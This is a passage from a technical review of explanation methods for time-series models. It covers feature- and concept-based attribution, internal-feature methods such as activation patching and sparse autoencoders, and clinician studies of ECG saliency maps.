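A segment score still shows where the evidence is without showing what about it mattered. GRAIL, the method that Menadjiev and colleagues propose, tries to supply both by scoring named features within named regions. One of their examples is a premature ventricular contraction, an extra heartbeat that starts in the lower chambers. The method has five steps:

1. It divides the beat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and several stretches of background, using cardiologists' annotations.
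2. It describes each region by its level, its slope, how much it varies, and the height and position of its main peak.
3. To remove a feature, it draws a replacement value from normal beats and generates a new curve for the region. The curve has to fit the remaining features and join the signal on either side. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random curves. This is GRAIL's answer to the missing "off" value.
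4. It gives each feature an Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that keeps the features of a region together.
5. It adds an unnamed feature to each region for any detail that the named ones can't reproduce, so that the scores add up exactly to the change in output.

Owen values prevent a region from gaining credit just because it has more features. Suppose a model adds 6 to its output only if three features are present, two of them in the QRS complex and one in the T wave. Shapley values give each feature 2, so the QRS complex gets 4 and the T wave gets 2. Owen values average only over the orders in which the two QRS features come one after the other, so each region gets 3 and each QRS feature gets 1.5.

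For the example beat, the QRS complex scored 5.70 in log-odds, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the abnormal class by about 300. Its level accounted for 4.16 of the 5.70 and was 4.9 standard deviations from normal. The QRS complex was the highest-scored region in 31 of 40 abnormal beats. A cardiologist can check a statement about the level of the QRS complex much more easily than one about sample 137.

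The wording still depends on the feature list. Cardiologists usually recognise these beats by a wide, misshapen QRS complex, but the list in this example has no entry for width. A wider spike can raise the average of the region, so "level" may be a proxy for width. GRAIL also has a clinical list that includes QRS width.

Outside medicine, the features of a signal may have no established names. On FordA, only 18% of the credit went to named features with the default generator, and about half with a rougher one. The rest went to unnamed details, so the scores added up but gave little information about what the network had used.

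GRAIL can also score inputs outside the signal, which no map of the signal can show. For a network that detected left-ventricular hypertrophy from an ECG together with age and sex, the average size of the score was 1.66 for age and 1.43 for the QRS complex. Age ranked first in 62.5% of cases.

### When the removal method decides the winner

Menadjiev and colleagues define faithfulness as the rank correlation between a region's score and the model's response when they remove that region. They ran every test twice, once replacing the region with a generated, plausible alternative (on-manifold removal) and once replacing it without trying to make the signal realistic (neutral removal). The table compares GRAIL with the best of twelve other methods in each test. Synth and Mixed are artificial, ECG and LUDB contain heart recordings, and FordA and Wafer contain industrial sensor data.

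| Dataset family | GRAIL, on-manifold | Best other, on-manifold | GRAIL, neutral | Best other, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Mixed | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Wafer | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL scored best in every comparison that used on-manifold removal and in none that used neutral removal. On Synth, the ranking of methods reversed completely between the two. IG had the best score there with neutral removal, 0.568, but scored −0.288 with on-manifold removal. GRAIL calculates its attribution scores by regenerating regions, so a test that also regenerates regions favors it, just as neutral removal favors methods that use simple replacements. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test"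 and report both sets of results for that reason. A claim that GRAIL is more faithful is therefore incomplete without the removal method.

On-manifold removal deserves less weight on Synth because the generated signals fit that dataset poorly. Its background is independent noise, which a generator of smooth curves imitates badly. By one measure, the distance between generated and real regions was 2.24 on Synth and 0.36 on ECG. GRAIL's largest lead is therefore on the dataset its generator imitates worst. In a separate run on Synth, replacing the Gaussian process with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data resembling its training data, lowered the on-manifold score only from 0.662 to 0.610 but raised the neutral score from −0.092 to 0.335.

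In Menadjiev and colleagues' own ECG results, eight of the twelve other methods had higher neutral scores than GRAIL. These figures don't support their further claim that GRAIL still wins on real data when the test uses its competitors' removal method.

The other methods were scored on the same regions as GRAIL, so the comparison mainly tests ways of calculating credit and isn't a clean test of the unit claim either. The study also measured stability, but chiefly to compare versions of GRAIL. Menadjiev and colleagues list a user study as their next step.

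Region borders mattered more here than in the comparison of eight segmentation methods. When GRAIL found the regions itself, its on-manifold score on ECG fell from 0.828 to 0.496. Part of this drop may come from the generator, which fitted the ECG data much worse with the new borders. On Wafer, which has no expert annotations, the regions GRAIL found scored 0.774, compared with 0.542 for the regions it was given.

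### Level, scale and trend

Some properties belong to no region. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, therefore give credit to six concepts that describe the whole series. They split a series $y(t)$ into

$$y = \text{trend} + \text{level} + \text{scale} \times (\text{slow} + \text{variance} \times \text{fast}).$$

The trend is a straight line, and the level, called bias in C-SHAP, is the average of what remains. Scale is the largest swing, and variance describes how the size of the fast fluctuations changes over time. To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training example, then reassembles the series and runs the model on it. Six concepts have only 64 combinations, so C-SHAP can calculate the Shapley values from all of them instead of a sample.

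This works well for the slope model from earlier, whose time-domain map changed when the whole series moved up by 10. If the training examples have no trend, C-SHAP assigns the output of 1 to the trend and nothing to the level, for both the original series and the raised one.

In the first case study, networks used an accelerometer above the right knee to distinguish standing, walking, sitting and lying. Level and scale had the highest average scores, which makes sense because level reflects the angle of the leg and scale reflects the size of its movement. The second case study used pressure readings from a simulated aircraft engine to predict how many cycles remained before failure. Trend ranked first, while a KernelSHAP map of one example spread its scores over the whole series.

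These examples suggest that concepts can be easier to read, but Jutte and colleagues did not test this with users or measure faithfulness or stability. They warn that extracting the components in a different order, or with different settings, could change the explanation.

The list of concepts can also leave out what the model uses. If a network recognised walking by the number of steps per second, C-SHAP would have to attribute the prediction to the slow or fast component, and the reader could not tell from either name that the rhythm mattered.

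*ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same concepts to produce counterfactuals, which are altered series that the model would classify differently. The search starts from a similar training series of another class. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly changes and recombines the concepts, favouring series that stay close to the original, change few concepts and look realistic. For one recording labelled "Walk", the model would have predicted "Sit" if the scale had been lower and the level had shifted. TimeX++ also produces altered series, but ConceptCF can change a global property directly instead of one time point at a time.

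In a comparison with five other methods, ConceptCF had the best sparsity, meaning it had to change the smallest share of units. On movement data it changed 29% of its six concepts on average, or fewer than two, while two of the other methods changed 100% of the time points. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of concepts and the second is a share of time points. Lowering the scale, for example, changes only one of the six concepts but alters nearly every time point in the recording.

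The distance between the original and altered series is measured in the same unit for every method. By that measure, ConceptCF was best on the movement data, but a simple method that changes individual time points stayed closer to the original series on the other four datasets. Jutte and colleagues recommend testing with users, since none of their measures shows whether people understand the explanations.

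### Concepts taken from the network

Methods that rely on labelled concepts may miss the concepts a network has learned, because their list of concepts is written in advance. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) raises this objection and looks for concepts in the network's activations instead.

ECLAD-ts collects the activations of several layers at each time point and groups time points with similar activations into clusters. Each cluster is a concept, and a plot highlights where it occurs. The method scores a concept by measuring how sensitive the gaps between the class outputs are to the input values at the concept's time points. A positive score means the concept helps the network separate the classes, and a negative score means it makes the prediction less certain.

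Holzapfel and colleagues tested ECLAD-ts on three artificial datasets with known local patterns, using three kinds of convolutional network and ten training runs for each. They measured how closely the concepts matched these patterns and whether the matching concepts had the highest scores. ECLAD-ts generally matched the patterns better than two other methods that extract concepts. When the patterns lay in different channels, it was the only one of the three whose concepts matched them. The experiments did not include ordinary time-point maps, so they don't show whether using units larger than a time point helped.

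In one artificial dataset, a short pattern appeared in the first class and only background in the second. A ResNet classified every validation series correctly, but its highest-scored concept was the uninterrupted background, above the concepts that marked the planted pattern. Holzapfel and colleagues call this shortcut learning. The shortcut is harmless on this dataset because only the pattern interrupts the background. In practice, a network that relies on this shortcut might mistake any other interruption for the pattern.

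On recordings of people drawing a prop gun or pointing a finger, the concepts covered an extra lift of the hand and an overshoot on the way down, two movements already known to separate the classes. On force measurements from a metal press, the concepts helped explain an error in which the network had apparently mistaken a slope in one class for one typical of the other.

The results of ECLAD-ts depend on how many concepts the user asks for. Holzapfel and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 and chose the number for their plots by eye. ECLAD-ts also assigns each time point to exactly one concept, whereas sparse autoencoders can find several at the same point. Someone still has to look at the highlighted stretches and decide what to call them.

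## Evidence from inside the models

Whether a saliency map leaves out something important depends on what the model computes. The hand-built examples only show what a model could compute, so researchers have begun to look inside trained models. They use two tools from language model research. Activation patching changes an internal value and measures the effect on the output. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activity into features that a person may be able to name.

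### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two inputs that produce different outputs. The researcher runs the model on the first input, saves an internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value when running the model on the second. If the output moves towards the first input's output, the model uses information carried by that value.

In a simple example, the network that separates 1 Hz from 4 Hz waves compares the averages of its low-pass and high-pass channels. With ideal filters and waves of amplitude 1, the low-pass average is 0.32 and the high-pass average is 0 for the 1 Hz wave, and the values are reversed for the 4 Hz wave. Copying the low-pass average from the 1 Hz run into the 4 Hz run produces a tie, and copying the high-pass average as well makes the network classify the wave as 1 Hz. This identifies the two numbers that determine the class, which the time-domain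 map did not. Finding out what they measure still requires testing the network on waves of many frequencies.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) patched a small transformer that identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing Japanese vowels. The model has three layers, each with eight attention heads that gather information from across the recording, and it was 97.6% accurate. Each recording has 12 channels and 25 time steps. The researchers chose two recordings of the same speaker, one in which the model recognised the speaker with near certainty and one in which it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.107.

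Copying the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer raised that probability by 0.89, to almost 1. Copying the output of head 6 alone raised it by 0.68. When the researchers copied head 6's output one time step at a time, the largest effect was 0.064, and all 25 effects added up to only 0.43.

Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.43 and 0.68 to time steps acting together. If they are right, scoring each time step separately misses part of the mechanism. But the gap may come from measuring the effects as probabilities, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.1 much less than one near 0.5. In log-odds, the 25 effects add up to about 3.9, slightly more than the whole head's effect of 3.4.

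Applying several patches at once gives better evidence that they interact. Together, the five strongest single-step patches from any head raised the probability to 0.54. Adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48, even though that patch had raised it when applied alone.

Each internal time step also draws on up to nine neighbouring steps of the recording, because the model has three convolutional layers before its first attention layer. Late steps were especially influential, but some of them may contain no speech, because the researchers padded short recordings with zeros, presumably at the end.

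In a second pair of recordings, head 3 had the strongest effect (0.19), so the importance of head 6 may be specific to the first pair. The study's only saliency maps show attention weights. For head 6, they mainly marked some of the last time steps, while patching had its largest effects at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23. Kalnāre and colleagues did not compare patching with gradients, Integrated Gradients (IG) or occlusion.

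### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that an internal value matters without showing what it represents. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the layer's activity and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a rising trend by the direction (1, 0), a daily cycle by (0, 1) and a sudden jump by (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could then mean a trend of strength 3 plus a cycle of strength 4, or a jump of strength 5. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features, so it would represent this activity as the jump, which takes only one.

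The autoencoder is a small network trained to copy a layer's activity $x$ using only a few features at a time. One common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}},\, k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the copy $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. It does not require the features to mean anything to a person, so researchers have to label them afterwards.

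### Features inside Chronos

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied this method to Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Chronos converts each value of a series into one of 4,096 symbols. Its 24 encoder layers process the past, and its 24 decoder layers produce the forecast. Mishra trained autoencoders at six places in the model. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

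Mishra labeled the features by running Chronos on artificial series with known properties, such as trends or jumps in level. Each feature got the label of the property its activity correlated with most strongly, or no label if every correlation was weak. The table shows the number of features with each label at three depths of the encoder, omitting a few labels with fewer than ten features.

| Label | Early | Middle | Final | Could a time map display it? |
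|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 112 | 1,024 | 1,307 | Yes, at the moment of the jump |
| High or low volatility | 82 | 296 | 398 | Partly, by marking where the stretch begins and ends |
| High or low frequency | 107 | 91 | 1,124 | Only if the frequency changes during the series |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 | No |
| Trend | 59 | 236 | 317 | Hardly |
| Noise | 32 | 413 | 315 | No, unless it is confined to one stretch |
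| Share of features with a label | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% | |

Mishra describes a progression from simple frequency features in the early encoder, through change detection in the middle, to a rich set of more abstract features at the end. The evidence for the first step is thin, because frequency accounts for about a quarter of the labelled features in both the early and the final layer, and the early layer has only 404 labelled features. The middle layer stands out more clearly, because about half of its labelled features respond to jumps.

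A time-domain map could mark those jumps, but a reader might not be able to tell whether the model had reacted to the change itself or to the new level after it. In the final layer, nearly three in five labelled features concern seasonality, frequency or trend, which usually aren't tied to a single moment that a map could mark.

Mishra also tested whether the features affect the forecasts. In each test, Mishra set one feature to zero, put the autoencoder's altered copy back into Chronos, and measured the change in forecast error (the continuous ranked probability score) on electricity transformer data. All 392 removals increased the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters.

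The results for the final layer suggest another explanation, that the autoencoder's imperfect copy may have caused nearly all of the increase in error, whichever feature was missing. In the larger of two tests there, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra removed the features cumulatively, the error stayed flat, at 3.59 near the start and 3.58 after all 200. If each feature carried separate information, removing 200 should do more damage than removing one.

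The middle layer provides better evidence. Removing a feature there raised the error by a median of 1.26, but removing feature 4616 raised it by 38.61. An imperfect copy can't easily explain such a large difference between features, so a few of them probably matter a lot.

Mishra infers from these results that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than periodic patterns. This inference combines two separate findings, that the middle layer has the most influential features and that jumps are its most common label. Mishra gives no label for feature 4616, and about three quarters of the layer's features are also unlabeled. The study does not compare the features with saliency maps.

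*Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification* reports a similar progression in four kinds of transformer classifier. Munasinghe and Wickramanayake trained a decoder to rebuild the input from the model's internal activity, then switched off one attention head at a time and measured which properties of the rebuilt series weakened. The lower layers mostly carried amplitude, sharp transitions and frequency, while the deeper layers mostly carried trend and seasonality. This test shows what information passes through a head, but not whether the classifier uses it, because it measures the rebuilt series instead of the predicted class.

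### Information that the forecast doesn't use

A model can contain information about a property without using it correctly. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine general-purpose forecasting models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3. They generated series from known formulas, then tried to recover properties such as slope and frequency by applying a linear formula to the models' internal activity. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the correlation between recovered and true values was at least 95% of that achieved by a reference method that was given the type of series and its other settings.

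They then made pairs of series that differed in only one property and had the same random noise. Let $\Delta \hat{y}$ be the difference between the model's two forecasts and $\Delta y$ the difference between the two true futures, each with its average subtracted. The response is

$$u = \frac{\langle \Delta \hat{y}, \Delta y \rangle}{\|\Delta y\|^2}.$$

Suppose the second series rises by 0.10 more per step than the first, but its forecast rises by only 0.046 more per step. Then $u$ is 0.46. A perfect response is 1, and a negative value means the forecast changed in the wrong direction. The median response was 0.46 times that of a reference forecaster that knew the type of series and its other settings. When the slope changed, three models' forecasts changed in the wrong direction.

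A list of features found inside such a model could include the slope, and a reader might wrongly assume that the forecast follows it. Saliency methods avoid this mistake because they measure a feature's effect on the output. Pairs of matched inputs test the mechanism more directly than either approach and require no access to the model's internals.

Editing the internal activity directly could produce the correct change in the forecast, so the later layers were able to respond. But changing the property in the input usually moved the activity in a different direction from the edit. Yang and colleagues caution that a successful edit doesn't prove the model normally uses the edited direction. The same caution applies to patching when the patched value would not normally occur with that input.

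### Comparisons with saliency maps

Few of these studies compare internal features with saliency maps of the same model. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) designed an autoencoder for forecasting models and tested it mainly on PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short stretches called patches. Some of the autoencoder's features apply to every channel and others to only one. A penalty discourages features from switching on or off between similar neighbouring patches.

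Two of the shared features correlated with the steepness of a patch (0.74 and 0.72), and two single-channel features correlated with volatility (both 0.60). Removing selected shared features shifted the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing control features that were active about as often. For single-channel features, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two. Liu and Xie compared each forecast made after a removal with one made from the autoencoder's complete copy, so copying errors can't explain these effects. But they chose the features for their high correlations, and most others may be harder to name.

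Their evaluation protocol asks whether the features provide information beyond saliency and occlusion, but they report no results for that comparison.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with saliency maps, but the method does not look inside the model. It trains an autoencoder on the series themselves and requires the model to make the same prediction for the rebuilt series as for the original. The faithfulness score is the squared change in the output after removing the features that the explanation marks as relevant. On five datasets, TimeSAE scored 1.78 to 2.15, compared with 0.89 to 1.00 for IG and 1.55 to 1.82 for TIMING.

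For TimeSAE, removing a feature means switching off a learned concept, which can change many time points at once. Its higher scores may therefore reflect larger changes to the input, as with the cepstrum. TimeSAE also recovered known explanations better than IG, scoring 0.741 against 0.418 on one electricity dataset. However, Oublal and colleagues report identical TimeSAE scores for this dataset and the artificial FreqShapes data, 0.741 for recovery and 2.12 for faithfulness, so one set may be mislabelled. The autoencoder also learns its own concepts, and the model being explained may use quite different ones.

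*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* provides the most useful comparison because it tests a method that uses the model's internal activity against saliency maps. The models use 48 hours of intensive care records, with more than 130 kinds of measurement, to predict outcomes such as death. The autoencoder learns 1,280 concepts, each with a few relevant measurements and up to four time windows. A separate network then selects the concepts that matter for each patient.

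The table shows the results of a deletion test, averaged over tasks and datasets. Higher scores mean that removing the most important measurements changed the prediction more. The test replaced each removed measurement with the same patient's nearest other reading of that kind, which is more realistic than zero.

| Model | Temporal Island autoencoder | IG | IG-style maps with temporal saliency rescaling | Random |
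|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Discrete transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

The rescaled maps come from Ismail and colleagues' two-step procedure. The autoencoder did better than both saliency methods on four of the five models, but much worse on STraTS, whose internal activity doesn't keep the different measurements separate enough for the method. The autoencoder's training may have given it an advantage, because the selecting network learned to choose concepts whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what the deletion test measures. IG has no such training. The selection step can't explain the whole lead, however, because it scored only 0.038 when applied to the raw internal activity.

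The time windows and the grouping of measurements by clinical system made the concepts easier to read but hardly affected the deletion scores, so an explanation can become more readable without becoming more faithful. Without the windows and grouping, a measure of how well each concept stayed within one clinical system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.

The paper also compared written explanations. A language model wrote one version from the concepts and another from IG's highest-scored measurements, and four clinicians compared 50 pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the concept version for its reasoning and its usefulness in deciding what to do, but rated the two nearly equal on faithfulness. In a second test that left out the concepts' names, the concepts no longer clearly beat scores for individual measurements, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the names. Another language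 model had written those names after examining data from example patients.

### Doubts about internal features

Sparse autoencoders are most useful when a model relies on superposition, and some forecasting models may not. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained a one-layer PatchTST that came close to the published three-layer version on several standard datasets and fell somewhat behind on others. Yıldırım then replaced part of the layer's activity with reconstructions by autoencoders of different sizes. If the activity contained many overlapping features, an autoencoder with more features should have preserved the forecasts better, but increasing the number of features eightfold changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average.

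Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold also had little effect, shifting the forecasts by 0.031 on average on data with a standard deviation of about 1. Liu and Xie found that some PatchTST features matter more than others, which is consistent with this result because a feature can have twice the effect of a control and still have a small effect.

Yıldırım connects these results to the success of very simple forecasters, some of which are a single linear layer. The mechanism claim is weaker for such a forecaster, as it was for the linear heartbeat model. However, the study examined only one part of a small model, trained separately on each dataset. A model such as Chronos, trained on many kinds of series, may need superposition, and Yıldırım suggests that medical recordings may require it too.

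The features may also reflect patterns in the data instead of anything the model has learned. Yıldırım cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders also extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random, untrained weights. Frequency features are an obvious candidate, since even the untrained two-weight filter described earlier responded differently to different frequencies. Repeating the Chronos analysis on an untrained copy would show how many of the labelled features depend on training, but Mishra does not report such a test.

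Even a feature that the model has learned and uses may mean little to the person reading the explanation. For this reason, De Felice and colleagues criticize research that explains a model's internal computations without asking whether they match how people reason, and call for semantic alignment. An engineer learns as little from "feature 4616" as a cardiologist does from "sample 137". Across all six places Mishra examined in Chronos, 82.8% of the features have no label. A label such as "jump in level" is easier to understand, but an engineer would still need to know whether the jump came from a power cut, a faulty sensor or a change in demand.

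## What people understand from a highlighted signal

The claim that single time points mean little to people can only be tested on people, and few researchers have done so. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. Of those studies, 43% did not validate their explanations, 37% only compared them with the medical literature, and 11% involved clinical experts. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) reports that tests without human participants also appear to be more common for time series in general.

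Some reader studies measure which explanation people prefer, while others test whether an explanation helps them with a task, such as predicting the model's output or noticing a mistake. Müller (2024) warns in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that preference and performance often diverge. People may like a saliency map, and trust the model more because of it, without performing any better.

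### Preferences for images, text and heartbeats

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) recruited 455 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran separate studies on photographs, tweets, spoken words and ECG heartbeats. For each question, participants saw an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and chose the better explanation.

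Most of the explanations highlighted parts of the input. Anchor instead gave an if-then rule, and explanation by example showed the training examples that the network treated as most similar to the input. The table gives the percentage of times participants chose each explanation when it was offered. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Explanation | Photographs | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
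| Gradient saliency map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| Similar examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |

Saliency maps did about as badly on photographs as on heartbeats, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the critics, because the scores only compare explanations with each other. Every choice has one winner and one loser, so each column averages 50% no matter how good the explanations are. Maps could have been far clearer on photographs than on heartbeats and still have lost to examples equally often.

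Text was the only kind of data for which highlighting did better than examples. This fits the argument, which Jeyakumar and colleagues also make, that words are meaningful units. However, the training tweets shown as examples sometimes seemed unrelated to the tweet being explained, so the examples were also weaker for text than for other kinds of data.

The ECG participants were not experts either. In the other studies, the researchers checked participants' attention by asking whether they agreed with the network's prediction. The average person couldn't judge a heartbeat, so the researchers had to supply the correct label in the ECG study. Participants may also have given accurate maps low ratings. Some maps highlighted the flat parts of a heartbeat, or the sky around an aeroplane, and the researchers suspect that people disliked explanations that didn't match their own idea of what should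 matter.

### Do maps of images help?

Saliency maps do not reliably help people even with images, although the usual contrast between images and signals assumes that they work well there. Müller reviewed 68 user studies that measured people's performance with such maps. Some studies found benefits, but it was quite common to find no effect or even worse performance.

Saliency maps helped more often when people had to work out something about the network, such as what it would predict, than when they had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the network, maps usually helped only when its prediction was wrong, while in tasks about the image they usually helped only when it was right, even though people most need help when it is wrong. The choice of saliency method made little difference. Müller also notes that automated measures of a map's quality typically don't match the results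 of user studies, so a good deletion score doesn't imply that a map is useful.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared separate groups of participants in an online experiment. Saliency maps helped people learn about some specific image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images. We would expect this result if the mechanism claim is correct.

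Familiar objects therefore don't guarantee a useful map. Signals could still be worse, but Müller's review can't settle that because it excluded time series.

### Clinicians and ECG heat maps

Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) interviewed two practising physicians for *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*. The physicians had experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology. The study's neural network predicted a patient's sex from a ten-second ECG and was right 74% of the time on new recordings. The physicians independently examined 15 Grad-CAM maps without knowing the patients' sex. The maps came from the normal ECGs for which the network was most certain of its prediction.

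Neither physician found a part of the waveform that the highlights consistently matched. They usually interpret each QRS complex separately, so they expected to see the same part of every complex marked. Most maps had no such pattern, and the physicians' confidence in the network fell.

This was a hard test for a heat map because doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no established sign to look for. The maps for women were also mostly dark blue, the colour for low importance. The physicians suggested that the network had learned male patterns and predicted "female" when they were absent, and a heat map has no obvious way to highlight a missing pattern.

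Grad-CAM may also have marked the wrong places. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 saliency methods on networks that diagnosed heart conditions from an averaged beat. When they altered the 30% of data points that each method scored highest, the area under the ROC curve fell from above 0.95 to about 0.50, or chance, with SmoothGrad's ranking, but only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM's. The physicians saw a different network, but the result makes it harder to blame their difficulty on the use of time points as the unit of explanation.

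In an earlier study, *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021), Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues had more success with the same technique. They present Grad-CAM maps as a way to see how a network measures heights and intervals in an ECG. According to Storås and colleagues, earlier findings of this kind suggested that the downslope of the QRS spike was important for predicting sex. Storås and colleagues suggest that their own maps might have been easier to read if the network had used an averaged beat instead of ten seconds of signal.

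The physicians' loss of confidence wasn't necessarily bad, because the network was wrong about one patient in four. A useful explanation would lower confidence in the wrong predictions and raise it in the right ones, but the interviews didn't measure whether these explanations did so.

Clinicians were slightly more positive in a study of a more familiar diagnosis. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The network looked for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The clinicians first judged each ECG without the saliency map, then rated the map from −3 to +3. The average was 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness, compared with 1.71 for confidence in the network's predictions.

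The clinicians noticed that the maps often emphasised two particular leads even when other leads showed obvious changes in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Their diagnoses were about as accurate as the network's, but they made these diagnoses before seeing the maps. The study therefore measured their opinions of the maps, not whether the maps improved their diagnoses.

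### Events that a clinician can name

The most favourable case for time-domain saliency is an expert looking at a familiar event. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) surveyed five clinical stakeholders about two illustrations. One was an ECG with the important stretches in red. The other showed the ECG with an average example of the predicted arrhythmia and a counterfactual that the model would classify as normal.

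All five people preferred the saliency map because it clearly showed the relevant regions. If they had no preference and chose between the two options at random, all five would still agree about one time in sixteen. They also judged illustrations and did not have to use them to make decisions.

Beck and John compared saliency maps of their own network with the signs that clinicians use. For a paced beat, the maps highlighted the sharp spike produced by the pacemaker. For left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, they highlighted the widened QRS complex. Clinicians can recognise either feature on sight, so showing them where it is may be enough of an explanation.

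The maps made less sense for atrial premature beats, which clinicians recognise because they come too early. The network received only 0.6 seconds of signal around each beat, starting 0.2 seconds before its peak, so the previous beat was usually outside the window. Even with a longer window, the reader would have had to work out that the interval between beats mattered. The network was also less reliable for this condition, and only 52% of the beats it labelled atrial premature really were. The researchers chose the examples for all these conditions themselves, and the maps varied between beats with the same diagnosis.

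Doctors may most need explanations when they have no familiar event to look for in the signal. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026), a review, describes interpretability as particularly important for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as high potassium or an increased risk of death. If a saliency map highlights the T wave in such a case, the doctor can name that part of the signal but may not know what about it should cause concern.

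### Finding reasons for a wrong prediction

A map can still mislead when it points to an event that people can name. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) watched 14 physicians think aloud as they used two interfaces for a network that sorted heartbeats into four classes. The baseline interface showed which features were important. The new one showed similar beats from the training data and let the physicians edit the input beat to see how the prediction changed.

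With the baseline, physicians often rationalised incorrect predictions. Some changed their own first assessment and searched the heartbeat for details that would justify the network's prediction. With the new interface, they could see whether similar beats belonged to different classes and relate the network's uncertainty to medical differences between them. They also used the editor to test their guesses about how the network made its predictions.

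Think-aloud sessions are better for studying how people reason than for measuring how much their decisions improve. Still, this behaviour is a more serious problem than a low preference rating, because the physicians understood the signal well enough to invent a plausible reason.

Arends and colleagues explain why ECG heat maps can lead to this mistake. A highlight on the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A cardiologist who expects one of these to matter may take the highlight as confirmation.

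The highlights can also change when a developer retrains the network. Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. For most saliency methods, the average correlation between maps of the same ECG was only 0.41 to 0.65. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because equally accurate networks can use different evidence. But a physician who found a convincing medical reason for one network's map might have needed a different reason for another's.

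### Naming the feature instead of its location

Arends and colleagues propose six levels of explanation for ECG models. Level 0 is a prediction alone, and a heat map reaches level 1 by showing a location. Level 2 shows how changing the ECG would affect the prediction. Level 3 names the feature, as GRAIL does when it attributes a prediction to the level of the QRS complex. Level 4 explains why the feature supports the diagnosis, and level 5 adds the patient's history and other evidence, as an expert would. The researchers did not test whether each higher level helps readers more than the one below it.

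FactorECG, a system developed at University Medical Center Utrecht, replaces the usual network with two models so that people can name the features behind a prediction. The first, a variational autoencoder trained on 1.1 million ECGs, compresses an averaged heartbeat into 32 numbers, called factors, of which it uses 21. The second, a simpler statistical model, makes the prediction from those factors. A user can find out what a factor represents by changing its value and watching how the redrawn heartbeat changes.

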